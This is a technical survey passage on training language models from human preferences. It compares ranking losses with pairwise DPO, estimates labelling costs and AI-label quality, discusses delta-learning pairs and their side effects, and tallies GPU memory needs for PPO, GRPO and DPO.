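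Under these assumptions both estimators converge on the true weights, and with $n$ rankings their errors shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The error bound for the whole-ranking estimator contains an extra factor of $K^2$, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose analysis. For large $n$, they show that both estimators' errors approach a normal distribution centred on zero and that the whole-ranking estimator has the smaller variance. Treating overlapping pairs as independent therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but makes it less precise.

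The theorem gives formulas for the two variances without a typical size for the difference. A simple case gives some idea of it. Suppose that the $K$ responses are equally good, and let $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. The precision that one prompt contributes, on a common scale, is then

$$\underbrace{\frac{K - H_K}{K-1}}_{\text{ranking fitted whole}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac{3K}{4(K+1)}}_{\text{ranking split into pairs}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac{K}{4}}_{\text{every pair judged separately}}.$$

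For four responses these come to 0.639, 0.600 and 1. A ranking fitted whole is therefore worth 64% of six separate judgments, or about 3.8 of them. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Responses ranked | Pairs derived | Worth in separate judgments, fitted whole | Worth in separate judgments, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

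Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes about 6% of the labels for four responses and 12% for nine. These figures would change if some responses were clearly better than others, but they suggest that the choice of loss matters much less than the number of responses. An experiment that uses four responses for the ranking loss and only two for pairwise DPO mainly tests the effect of extra data.

Better estimates don't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset. This happens because the estimated rewards for responses that the data barely cover can be far too high by chance. They fix this by lowering the estimates for such responses, which works with either estimator.

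### Ranking losses compared with pairwise DPO

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (PRO, 2024) and *LiPO* (2024) were two early methods for training language models on ranked lists. PRO used a likelihood for the whole list. LiPO used losses from learning-to-rank, a field whose methods order search results, and accounted for numerical labels on the responses.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, later tested PRO on programming answers from Stack Exchange, where members vote on answers and questioners pick one. They trained Llama2-7B and scored it with two preference measures of their own. On PrefHit, PRO scored 0.303, against 0.250 for pairwise DPO and 0.257 for DPO's Plackett–Luce version. PRO had the lowest PrefRecall score, at 0.661, against 0.813 for pairwise DPO and 0.807 for the Plackett–Luce version.

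*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Five models of varying ability answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model scored and sorted the answers. The researchers kept a ranking only if each response scored at least 0.5 above the next, which left 1,675 prompts for training. Pairwise DPO and Plackett–Luce DPO ran for the same number of steps, with ten pairs in each pairwise batch for every ranking in a Plackett–Luce batch. A ranking of five responses contains ten pairs, so both methods apparently trained on the same responses.

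Wu and colleagues also compared the two losses before testing their robust version. They used UltraFeedback's own four responses per prompt, which a language model had rated. The table shows the correlation between each trained model's ordering of held-out responses and the reference ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The Qwen2.5 rows are from Haldar and colleagues, who used Spearman's correlation, and the Qwen3 rows are from Wu and colleagues, who used Kendall's.

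| Model | Responses ranked | Pairwise DPO | Plackett–Luce DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 0.298 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0.316 | 0.362 |

The ranking loss did better in four of the five rows, but mostly by very little. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference is about as large as the standard error. The largest gain was for Qwen3-8B, which ordered roughly 68% of pairs correctly instead of 66%. Wu and colleagues trained their DPO baseline on chosen–rejected comparisons, so some of that gain may come from responses or pairs that the baseline did not use.

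Changing the form of the loss had a larger effect than moving from pairs to lists. Haldar and colleagues propose a method called f-RPO, which trains the policy to separate the higher-ranked responses in comparisons from the lower-ranked ones. Its two best versions reached 0.149 and 0.165 on the smallest model, compared with 0.113 for Plackett–Luce DPO. When GPT-4.1 mini compared text generated by trained Llama 8B models with text from the untrained base model, one version of f-RPO won 55.3% of the time and Plackett–Luce DPO won 48.6%. Since f-RPO also has a pairwise form, its advantage may have little to do with the rankings.

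*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) introduces Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), a method for labels that give the best response or the top few in order. One version of RCPO extends DPO with the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking one choice at a time. The other uses a Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. For example, if each swapped pair halves the probability, the central order of four responses has a probability of 20%, and each order with one swapped pair has 10%. Tang and Feng chose a measure of distance that is easier to fit than the number of swapped pairs.

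Tang and Feng report that RCPO consistently outperformed competing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the Mallows version also did well with ordinary pairs. In Haldar and colleagues' tests, it beat Plackett–Luce DPO on generated text for all four models (61.7% to 51.3% for Gemma 2B), although both methods trained on the same rankings.

The strongest evidence for modelling comparisons jointly comes from code generation. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) ranked programs by the tests they passed. One program beats another if it passes all the same tests and at least one more. If each passes a test that the other fails, the two stay unordered. The paper's method, POLPO, sums the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every complete ranking that agrees with the known comparisons. The baseline applied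 the standard DPO loss to each known comparison separately. Both methods sampled eight responses per prompt from the policy being trained and used the same rule to compare them.

On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Qwen3-0.6B solved 44.7% with POLPO and 39.7% with pairwise DPO, while Qwen3-4B solved 67.9% and 66.3% respectively. On APPS, a set of harder programming problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model solved 25.9% with POLPO and 21.7% with pairwise DPO, in one training run each. On IFM5, a test of following several instructions at once, POLPO scored 61.3% and pairwise DPO 61.0%. A saving of around a tenth of the labels seems too small to explain a five-point gain, so the way each loss spreads its updates over a group of responses may matter more. Test results are also far more consistent than human preferences, which favours any method that relies on the whole order.

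### A baseline with fewer responses

In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) built rankings without a judge. They started with a detailed video caption and had a language model add one error at a time, so the number of errors determined the order. They trained Plackett–Luce DPO on the whole chain of captions and pairwise DPO on only the top two. A third method, multi-preference optimization (MPO), used every caption but treated all those below the first as equally bad.

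This design separates the effect of extra captions from the effect of their order. For PerceptionLM-1B on one video dataset, a language model rated the captions' relevance at 7.57 out of 10 after both pairwise DPO and MPO, and 7.67 after ranking. The extra captions raised this score only when the loss also used their order. People preferred the ranking model's captions to DPO's 56% of the time and to MPO's 53% of the time. Each comparison used 100 videos, so either result could easily be due to chance.

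Blume and colleagues also found that longer chains gave better results. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ranking clearly outperformed pairwise DPO only when training also updated the part of the model that processes the video. Ranking scored 7.46 for relevance and DPO 7.35 when that part was trainable, compared with 7.34 and 7.33 when it was frozen. The captions in a chain differ in small visual details, so the finer ordering helps little if training can't improve how the model processes those details.

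### Rankings for reward models

Fewer studies directly compare the two losses for training reward models. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compares them in robotics, using a simulated robot arm that learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. In each round, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked groups of three, four or five images by how close the task was to completion. One version trained its reward model on these rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss, and the other split the same kind of rankings into pairs. Both received four rankings per round.

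Across the nine combinations of task and ranking length, the arm succeeded 52% of the time on average with the Plackett–Luce loss and 54% with the split rankings. The largest difference in favour of Plackett–Luce was on the button task with five images, at 26% against 7% (p = 0.045, or 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons). A baseline that received only four single pairs per round, which gave it much less information, averaged 55%. The experiment shows no sign of a large benefit from the Plackett–Luce loss, but it could have missed a moderate one, because it had five runs per setting and standard errors of up to 22 points.

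Katkuri and colleagues also describe a theoretical finding by Lee, Yi and Oh that longer rankings can reduce the number of labels needed if their items are chosen to be informative. In practice, though, Lee, Yi and Oh got better results with less computation by splitting the rankings into pairs. Katkuri and colleagues picked their own images at random, not for how informative they were.

### Problems with longer rankings

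Someone who ranks four responses has to order even those that are close in quality. In the student example, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 62% chance that C ranks above D, compared with 88% for A above D. The lower half of the order is therefore much noisier than a comparison of the best and worst responses. Some responses have no meaningful order. Blume and colleagues imagine two captions for a picture of an empty table, one mentioning a bowl of fruit and the other a pitcher of water. Both are wrong, and forcing a labeller to rank one above the other only adds noise. POLPO avoids this by leaving such pairs unordered. Haldar and colleagues avoided it by discarding rankings with close scores, so their results are weak evidence about the rankings that people would produce.

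Wu and colleagues measured the effect of noise by corrupting the training rankings. In one test they swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores in every ranking. Plackett–Luce DPO fell from 0.288 to 0.244 on Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.362 to 0.322 on Qwen3-8B. Pairwise DPO fell by similar amounts, from 0.298 to 0.261 on the smaller model and from 0.316 to 0.281 on the larger one.

Moving a lower-ranked response to the top of every ranking did far more damage. On Qwen3-8B, pairwise DPO dropped to 0.039 and Plackett–Luce DPO to 0.103. The robust version, which gives some weight to the worst possible order, scored highest at 0.146. A ranking with this kind of error still contains useful comparisons. If D moves to the top of the ranking A, B, C, D, the three pairs that include D are wrong, but A, B and C are still in the right order.

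Noise also limited the benefit of longer lists when the policy generated its own responses and a reward model ranked them. Ranking four responses instead of two did not help Qwen3-8B under the standard loss. The reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's on 67.2% of prompts with pairs and 65.6% with lists of four. With the robust loss at its best common setting, the figures were 69.5% with pairs and 71.9% with lists of four.

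Tang and Feng's pairwise Mallows loss also reduces the influence of a mislabelled pair, because it levels off at a fixed maximum. Under DPO, a pair with a margin of −10 has a loss of about 10, and the loss keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative.

Another weakness is the Plackett–Luce model's assumption that the relative odds of choosing two responses don't depend on what else is in the list. Suppose people prefer the polite draft A to the plain advice B 73% of the time, which corresponds to rewards of 2 and 1. If a near-copy of A with the same reward is added, people who see the two drafts as interchangeable would still pick B first 27% of the time, but the Plackett–Luce model predicts only 16%. Each pair still fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, since either draft beats B 73% of the time. Splitting the ranking into pairs therefore avoids an error that comes from fitting it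 whole. Near-copies are common when one model writes all the responses, so the small statistical advantage of the whole-ranking loss may disappear in practice. Tang and Feng's framework can use other choice models, including some that allow similar responses to share the same random error.

Longer lists also require more computation per batch. A batch of 16 pairs contains 32 responses, while a batch of 16 nine-response rankings contains 144, and the model has to process all of them before it updates. Calculating the loss itself takes little time. In Yamashita and colleagues' coding experiments, the POLPO loss added less than 0.1% to training time, even though it accounts for every ranking consistent with the test results.

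### Whether the benefit depends on the training method

Fitting the full ranking reduces the variance for DPO just as it does for the reward model in RLHF. Zhu and colleagues studied how to estimate a reward function, and DPO estimates one implicitly, through the policy's probabilities. In their theoretical analysis, Wu and colleagues assume a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, plus a term shared by all responses to a prompt. The implicit reward then has the linear form that Zhu and colleagues assume, and the shared term cancels within each ranking.

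The experimental evidence for using rankings is more favourable with DPO, but researchers have tested ranking losses much more often with DPO, and the robotics study was too small to show that reward models benefit less. If DPO were trained on full rankings and a reward model on single pairs, only DPO would have any advantage that rankings provide.

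## What preference labels cost and how many are needed

A preference label costs the same for RLHF and DPO because the labeller reads the same two responses and makes the same choice. The second of the four claims, that labelling costs less for DPO, can therefore be true only if DPO needs fewer labels or needs them less often.

The total cost of labelling is the price of a usable label times the number of labels per round times the number of rounds. The price depends on who does the labelling and what the team asks them to do. The number of labels per round depends mostly on how clear the preferences are and how reliable the labellers are. The number of rounds depends on how far the policy moves from the models that generated the labelled responses. The training method doesn't affect the price of a label, but it can affect the number of labels per round and the number of rounds.

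### The price of a human comparison

Most of the price of a preference label is reading time multiplied by a wage. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites about three minutes per evaluation, which comes to $0.75 at $15 an hour. Harder material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. That comparison would cost $2.10 at $18 an hour, the Prolific rate reported in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026). Short texts cost much less to label. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid $416 for hate-speech labels on 5,000 TikTok comments, or about 8 cents per comment, which covers 25 seconds of work at the study's wage.

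A commonly cited price of $0.67 per comparison is an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), not an amount anyone paid. The paper applies Google Cloud's list price for text classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, to a 304-word example. This leaves out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) reuses the estimate, and the range of $0.50 to $1.00 in *Balancing the Budget* (2025) comes from a 2021 paper.

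Changing the annotation format can lower the price per pair. In the text-span study, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per annotation, 9% longer than without the marking. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite formed a new pair with the original. One annotation produced 10.4 pairs on average, so the price per pair fell from $2.10 to about $0.22. The two texts in each extra pair differ only by small edits, so these pairs are unlikely to be as informative as ten separate comparisons.

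According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the labelling company Scale AI bases pay on the project, the expertise required and regional living costs.

Teams also pay for labels they can't use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers nominally cost $41 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.

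For buying labels on a larger scale, Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a fairly small contract as one that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over roughly six weeks. Buyer and vendor refine the instructions in the early weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of those batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. In the final weeks, a team without a working training pipeline may still be collecting comparisons between responses from models it has little confidence in. At $2.10 each, $500,000 would buy about 238,000 comparisons, before accounting for the vendor's margin, second opinions and discarded batches.

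### Dataset sizes and agreement

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show how a team can spend its budget on better labels instead of more labels. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023), one annotator rated each response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three annotators per response and added two more when the first three disagreed strongly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) again used three to five, and required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering work experience for code.

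| Dataset | Size | Labellers | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 33,000 prompts with 4–9 ranked responses | About 40 | 72.6% between labellers |
| Anthropic, 2022 | About 162,000 pairs | Crowdworkers, about 20 of whom produced most of the early data | About 63% with Anthropic's researchers |
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 pairs | Not listed here | Higher for clearly different responses |
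| HelpSteer | 37,120 rated responses | About 200 | One annotator per response |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs of rated responses | About 1,000 | κ = 0.465 at first, 0.791 in the final data |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 | κ = 0.890 in the final data |

κ is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. NVIDIA used a weighted version that counts large disagreements more heavily, so its figures can't be compared with the percentages.

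The rise from 0.465 to 0.791 came partly from clearer guidelines and partly from removing disagreement. The HelpSteer2 team kept the three annotations that agreed best, dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and deleted about 10% of samples because the remaining ratings still differed too much. About half of all annotations were excluded from the final dataset. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.389 for a larger, less filtered set of HelpSteer2 preference labels and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per pair. These lower values are probably closer to the agreement a team will get from its labellers before cleaning.

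Careful labelling can make up for a small dataset. NVIDIA trained a reward model based on Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2, and it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model chooses the better response. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's data, which has more than ten times as many pairs. HelpSteer2 also has newer responses and five ratings for each one, which could also explain the difference.

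No single number of labels is enough in every case. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset size, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons should help about as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. In *Llama 2*, accuracy was still improving with all the data Meta had collected. For DPO, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that performance peaked at different amounts of preference data for different tasks, so a larger dataset can make a model worse at some of them.

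### Whether ranking saves money

A labeller can sort four responses with at most five comparisons, and the ranking gives six preference pairs. For nine responses, the most efficient sorting method takes at most 19 comparisons and gives 36 pairs.

In *HRLAIF* (2024), three annotators judged each pair of responses, at a cost of ¥6.3 (roughly $0.90) per pair. The paper puts the cost of labelling all 36 pairs from nine responses at about ¥150, although 36 times ¥6.3 is ¥227. At ¥6.3 each, 19 comparisons would cost ¥120.

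These counts overstate the benefit of ranking, because pairs from the same ranking overlap. By the earlier calculation, a ranking of nine similar responses, split into pairs, is worth about 11 separate judgments, fewer than the 19 comparisons the labeller may have made. Ranking saves effort by reducing reading, since 11 separate pairs contain 22 responses and the ranking contains only nine. For a ranking of four, which is worth 3.6 judgments, the labeller reads four responses instead of about seven. Ranking cuts the reading by roughly half, provided that the labeller can remember the responses without rereading them.

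Responses become harder for annotators to judge as the number per prompt grows. NVIDIA went from four responses per prompt in HelpSteer to two in HelpSteer2 to reduce their mental load and get better ratings.

### Why close calls are expensive

Suppose a team wants to establish that people prefer one response to another. If opinion were evenly split, the share of $n$ voters choosing the first response would fall within $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$ of 50% about 95% of the time. A true preference of 55% is five percentage points from an even split. The number of votes that makes the margin of error equal to that gap is

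$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 384.$$

A 75% preference is five times as far from an even split as a 55% preference, so it needs one twenty-fifth as many votes, or about 15. The table prices each vote at $0.75 and uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert each preference into a reward difference.

| Share preferring the better response | Reward difference | Votes needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
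| 55% | 0.20 | 384 | $288 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 96 | $72 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 15 | $11 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 | $4.50 |

With 384 votes, a true 55% preference would pass the test only about half the time. The team would need about 780 votes for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 29 votes for the same chance of detecting a 75% preference.

Training doesn't require this much certainty about each pair. A model learns from patterns across many pairs, so 384 votes on different pairs are usually more useful than 384 votes on the same one. Labels for close pairs are still poor value. When 55% of people prefer a response, a single label is wrong 45% of the time. Asking three people and taking the majority triples the price but raises the chance of a correct label only from 55% to 57%. When 75% of people prefer a response, the same spending raises that chance from 75% to 84%.

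Many teams therefore drop close pairs. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, discarded any pair for which they couldn't determine a preference. This saves money, but it leaves a model with fewer examples of subtle preferences to learn from, whether the team uses RLHF or DPO.

### What the training method changes

A trained reward model can score new responses without further human labelling. Meta's PPO runs for Llama 2 used batches of 512 responses for 200 to 400 iterations, so the reward model scored between 102,000 and 205,000 responses in each run. Paying people $0.75 to judge each one would have cost between $77,000 and $154,000.

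Offline DPO can reuse its stored pairs, but it gets no feedback on new kinds of responses the policy learns to write during training. Theorists have also proved that a reward model can need fewer labels than DPO in some settings. If labels are the main expense, both points are arguments for RLHF, even though DPO is usually described as cheaper.

However, the saving comes from having a reward model, which a DPO team can also train. Lambert describes a variant called D2PO, in which a reward model labels new responses during DPO training. With either method, the reward model's scores add no new human judgments. A reward model that has mistakenly learned to favour long answers will also favour them when it labels new responses.

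Reward models also need new labels as the policy improves. Anthropic found that its reward models were worse at comparing two high-scoring responses, which are harder to tell apart and were rare in the training data. A better policy produces more of these responses, so Anthropic gave crowdworkers updated RLHF models roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons, about 14% of the total. Meta likewise trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat as new batches of labels arrived.

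Stored DPO pairs also become outdated as the policy stops producing responses like them. An outdated reward model can do more harm, because PPO pushes the policy toward any response that the reward model scores too highly. But a team that wants several rounds of improvement may need new labels with either method.

### Labels from AI models

Language models can also do the labelling. Training with a reward model built on their labels is often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). DPO can use the same labels. The table compares published estimates of the cost of human and AI labelling.

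| Source | Year | Item labelled | Person | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | 2023 | Pair of summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* | 2023 | One evaluation | $0.75 | $0.05 |
| *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* | 2024 | Pair, with each response scored three times by GPT-4o | $0.67 | About $0.01 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 2026 | Short comment, labelled by GPT-5.2 | $0.083 | $0.001 |

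AI labels cost about a tenth as much as human labels in 2023 and about an eightieth as much in the 2026 study. A preference pair is much longer than a TikTok comment, so labeling one with AI costs more than a tenth of a cent. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-4o's annotations for the Tülu 3 preference data cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or less than 4 cents per prompt, including scores for several responses.

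AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, but they can be inaccurate. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled nine responses for ¥0.32, about a five-hundredth of the human price, but human checkers agreed with only 58.6% of its preferences. Checking final answers first on maths and multiple-choice questions raised agreement to 68.4% and added ¥0.03 to the cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and stronger ones do better, but personal preferences are still difficult to judge. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Llama 3.3 70B rated personalized responses at 4.0 on average, while people rated them at 3.2, and its ratings correlated only weakly with theirs (0.38).

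### Sending the hard cases to people

A team can have an AI model label every pair of responses and pay people to correct the likely mistakes. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to find them. GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then sorted the pairs by how much higher the reward model scored the response GPT-4o had chosen than the other one. GPT-4o was usually right when its choice scored much higher. Most of its errors were in pairs where the two scores were close or the other response scored higher. The researchers replaced a batch of these labels with human ones, gave the corrections extra weight, trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

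The RLTHF paper supports the method's reputation for needing only 6–7% of the usual human labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of Reddit summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The final reward model then relabelled each full dataset for DPO training. The table shows how often the resulting models beat the supervised model they started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

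| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The 6–7% is a share of labels, not of annotation cost. Xu and colleagues took the human labels from existing datasets, so nobody labelled the selected pairs for the experiment. Those pairs are harder than average and would probably take people longer to label. A team can use the final reward model either to relabel data for DPO or to train with PPO.

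*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* describes a less selective mix in which people label 15% of the examples. It estimates an average cost of $0.10 per example, about a sixth of the price it gives for human labelling. AI models can also help human annotators. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could consult search engines and language models, whereas NVIDIA banned language models for HelpSteer3-Preference and allowed only web searches.

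### Pairs that need no judge

Delta learning requires no annotation. A stronger and a weaker model from the same family each answer a prompt, and the stronger model's answer is automatically labelled as preferred. Some of these labels will be wrong because the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer. Geng and colleagues argue that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality within a pair, even if neither response is as good as its own.

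One experiment demonstrated this with the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, because the model learned to favor more headings and took this so far that it turned nearly every word into one.

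In a more practical test, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the Tülu 3 preference data with responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the preferred ones and responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks, without the $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 later used the same method with a much wider gap in model size, pairing Qwen 3 models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 combined 125,000 of these delta pairs with 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The Olmo 3 developers found that the delta pairs and the GPT-judged pairs improved different skills.

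Relying on a single pair of models worked poorly in later experiments. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with DPO. The original dataset, which used responses from many models and an AI judge, raised the model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points. Versions that used responses from only one stronger and one weaker model lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

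They attribute the gap to stylistic habits. If the stronger model has a stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the weaker one in a share $p_r$, that feature alone identifies the preferred response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the accuracy is 75%, and collecting more pairs won't lower it. The policy can then reduce its loss by copying the formatting instead of improving its answers. Curci and colleagues fixed part of the problem for most of the models they tested by drawing responses from more models, still without a judge. The formula describes the dataset, so a reward model trained on the same pairs could learn the same shortcut.

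Less visible habits can spread too. Blank and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage, although the data contained no obvious examples of this. Training on the delta pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%. The stronger Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the weaker one, and DPO had taught Olmo to imitate that difference as well as the difference in quality. Some of the money a team saves on judging will probably go to checking for such side effects.

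### A worked budget

Consider a company that wants to improve a customer-service model in two rounds, with 10,000 usable pairs in each. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- A comparison takes four minutes at $18 an hour, or $1.20.
- Three people judge every pair, which makes $3.60.
- The company discards a quarter of the pairs, so each usable pair costs $4.80.
- An AI judge costs $0.04 per pair.

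Vendor fees, computing time and the cost of generating responses are extra. Training on the labels costs little compared with human labelling. In *Balancing the Budget*, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. Training with PPO costs more, but doesn't change the cost of the labels.

| Labelling plan | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
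| People label one round, and training stops there | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| People label both rounds | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| People label the first round and 2,000 pairs in the second, and a reward model labels the rest | $57,600 | $57,600 with a reward model, $96,000 without |
| An AI judge labels both rounds, and people relabel the hardest 7% | $7,520 | $7,520 |
| Delta pairs in both rounds | $0 | $0 |

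The third plan uses 2,000 new human-labeled pairs to update the reward model after the policy has changed. These pairs make up 17% of the plan's human labels, slightly more than the 14% in Anthropic's weekly updates. If the reward model needed 10,000 new pairs to stay accurate, the plan would cost as much as having people label both rounds. The cost estimate for the fourth plan assumes that hard pairs take no longer to label than average. If they took twice as long, the plan would cost $14,240, less than a third of the price of one round of human labels.

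The two methods differ in labeling cost only in the third plan, by $38,400. A DPO team can avoid that difference by training a reward model to label its new pairs.

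## Memory needed to train with each method

DPO usually needs less memory than RLHF. When all the models are the same size, RLHF with PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO to hold them. The gap nearly disappears when the reward and value models are much smaller than the policy, or when all the models share one set of weights. Most of PPO's extra memory goes to its value model, because that model is trained, and training a model takes far more memory than running one.

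### What takes up memory

Language models train on GPUs or similar chips, each with a fixed amount of fast memory. The larger version of the A100, a GPU used in several of the studies below, has 80 GB. A run that exceeds the limit even briefly will crash, so peak memory use matters more than average use.

Much of the memory used in training holds values stored for every parameter. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Most teams also use mixed precision, computing with 16-bit numbers while keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost. In a common 16-bit format, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, because the next number the format can represent is about 1.008.

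| Stored for each parameter | Trained model | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 bytes | – |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 bytes | – |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 bytes | – |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same totals of 16 and 2 bytes. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with this combination of 16-bit weights, 32-bit copies and Adam.

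Two other uses of memory depend on the amount of text rather than the number of parameters. Activations are the intermediate results that a model saves while processing a text, to compute gradients later. The key–value cache stores results for earlier tokens while a model generates text, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The next few calculations leave out both.

### A 7-billion-parameter example

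If every model has 7 billion parameters, each trained model takes up 7 × 16 = 112 GB and each frozen one takes up 7 × 2 = 14 GB. RLOO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that don't use a value model.

| | PPO | RLOO or GRPO | DPO | DPO with stored reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 112 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Value model (trained) | 112 GB | – | – | – |
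| Reference model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB | – |
| Reward model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB | – | – |
| Total | 252 GB | 140 GB | 126 GB | 112 GB |

PPO needs at least four 80 GB GPUs for these models, and each of the other methods needs at least two. RLHF also requires training a reward model, but this takes 112 GB and finishes before reinforcement learning starts, so it doesn't raise peak memory. Keeping a reward model in memory to label new pairs during DPO training raises DPO's total to 140 GB, the same as for RLOO or GRPO.

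### The cost of the value model

The value model predicts the policy's rewards, and the policy changes throughout PPO training, so the value model has to be trained too. It therefore needs eight times as much memory as a frozen reward model of the same size. In the example, dropping the value model saves 112 GB, compared with 14 GB for the reward model.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) replace the value model's predictions with a comparison between responses. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. In the earlier example, the student's four responses had rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. The best one gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so training makes it more likely, and the worst gets 0 − 1.17 = −1.17. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides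 by the group's standard deviation.

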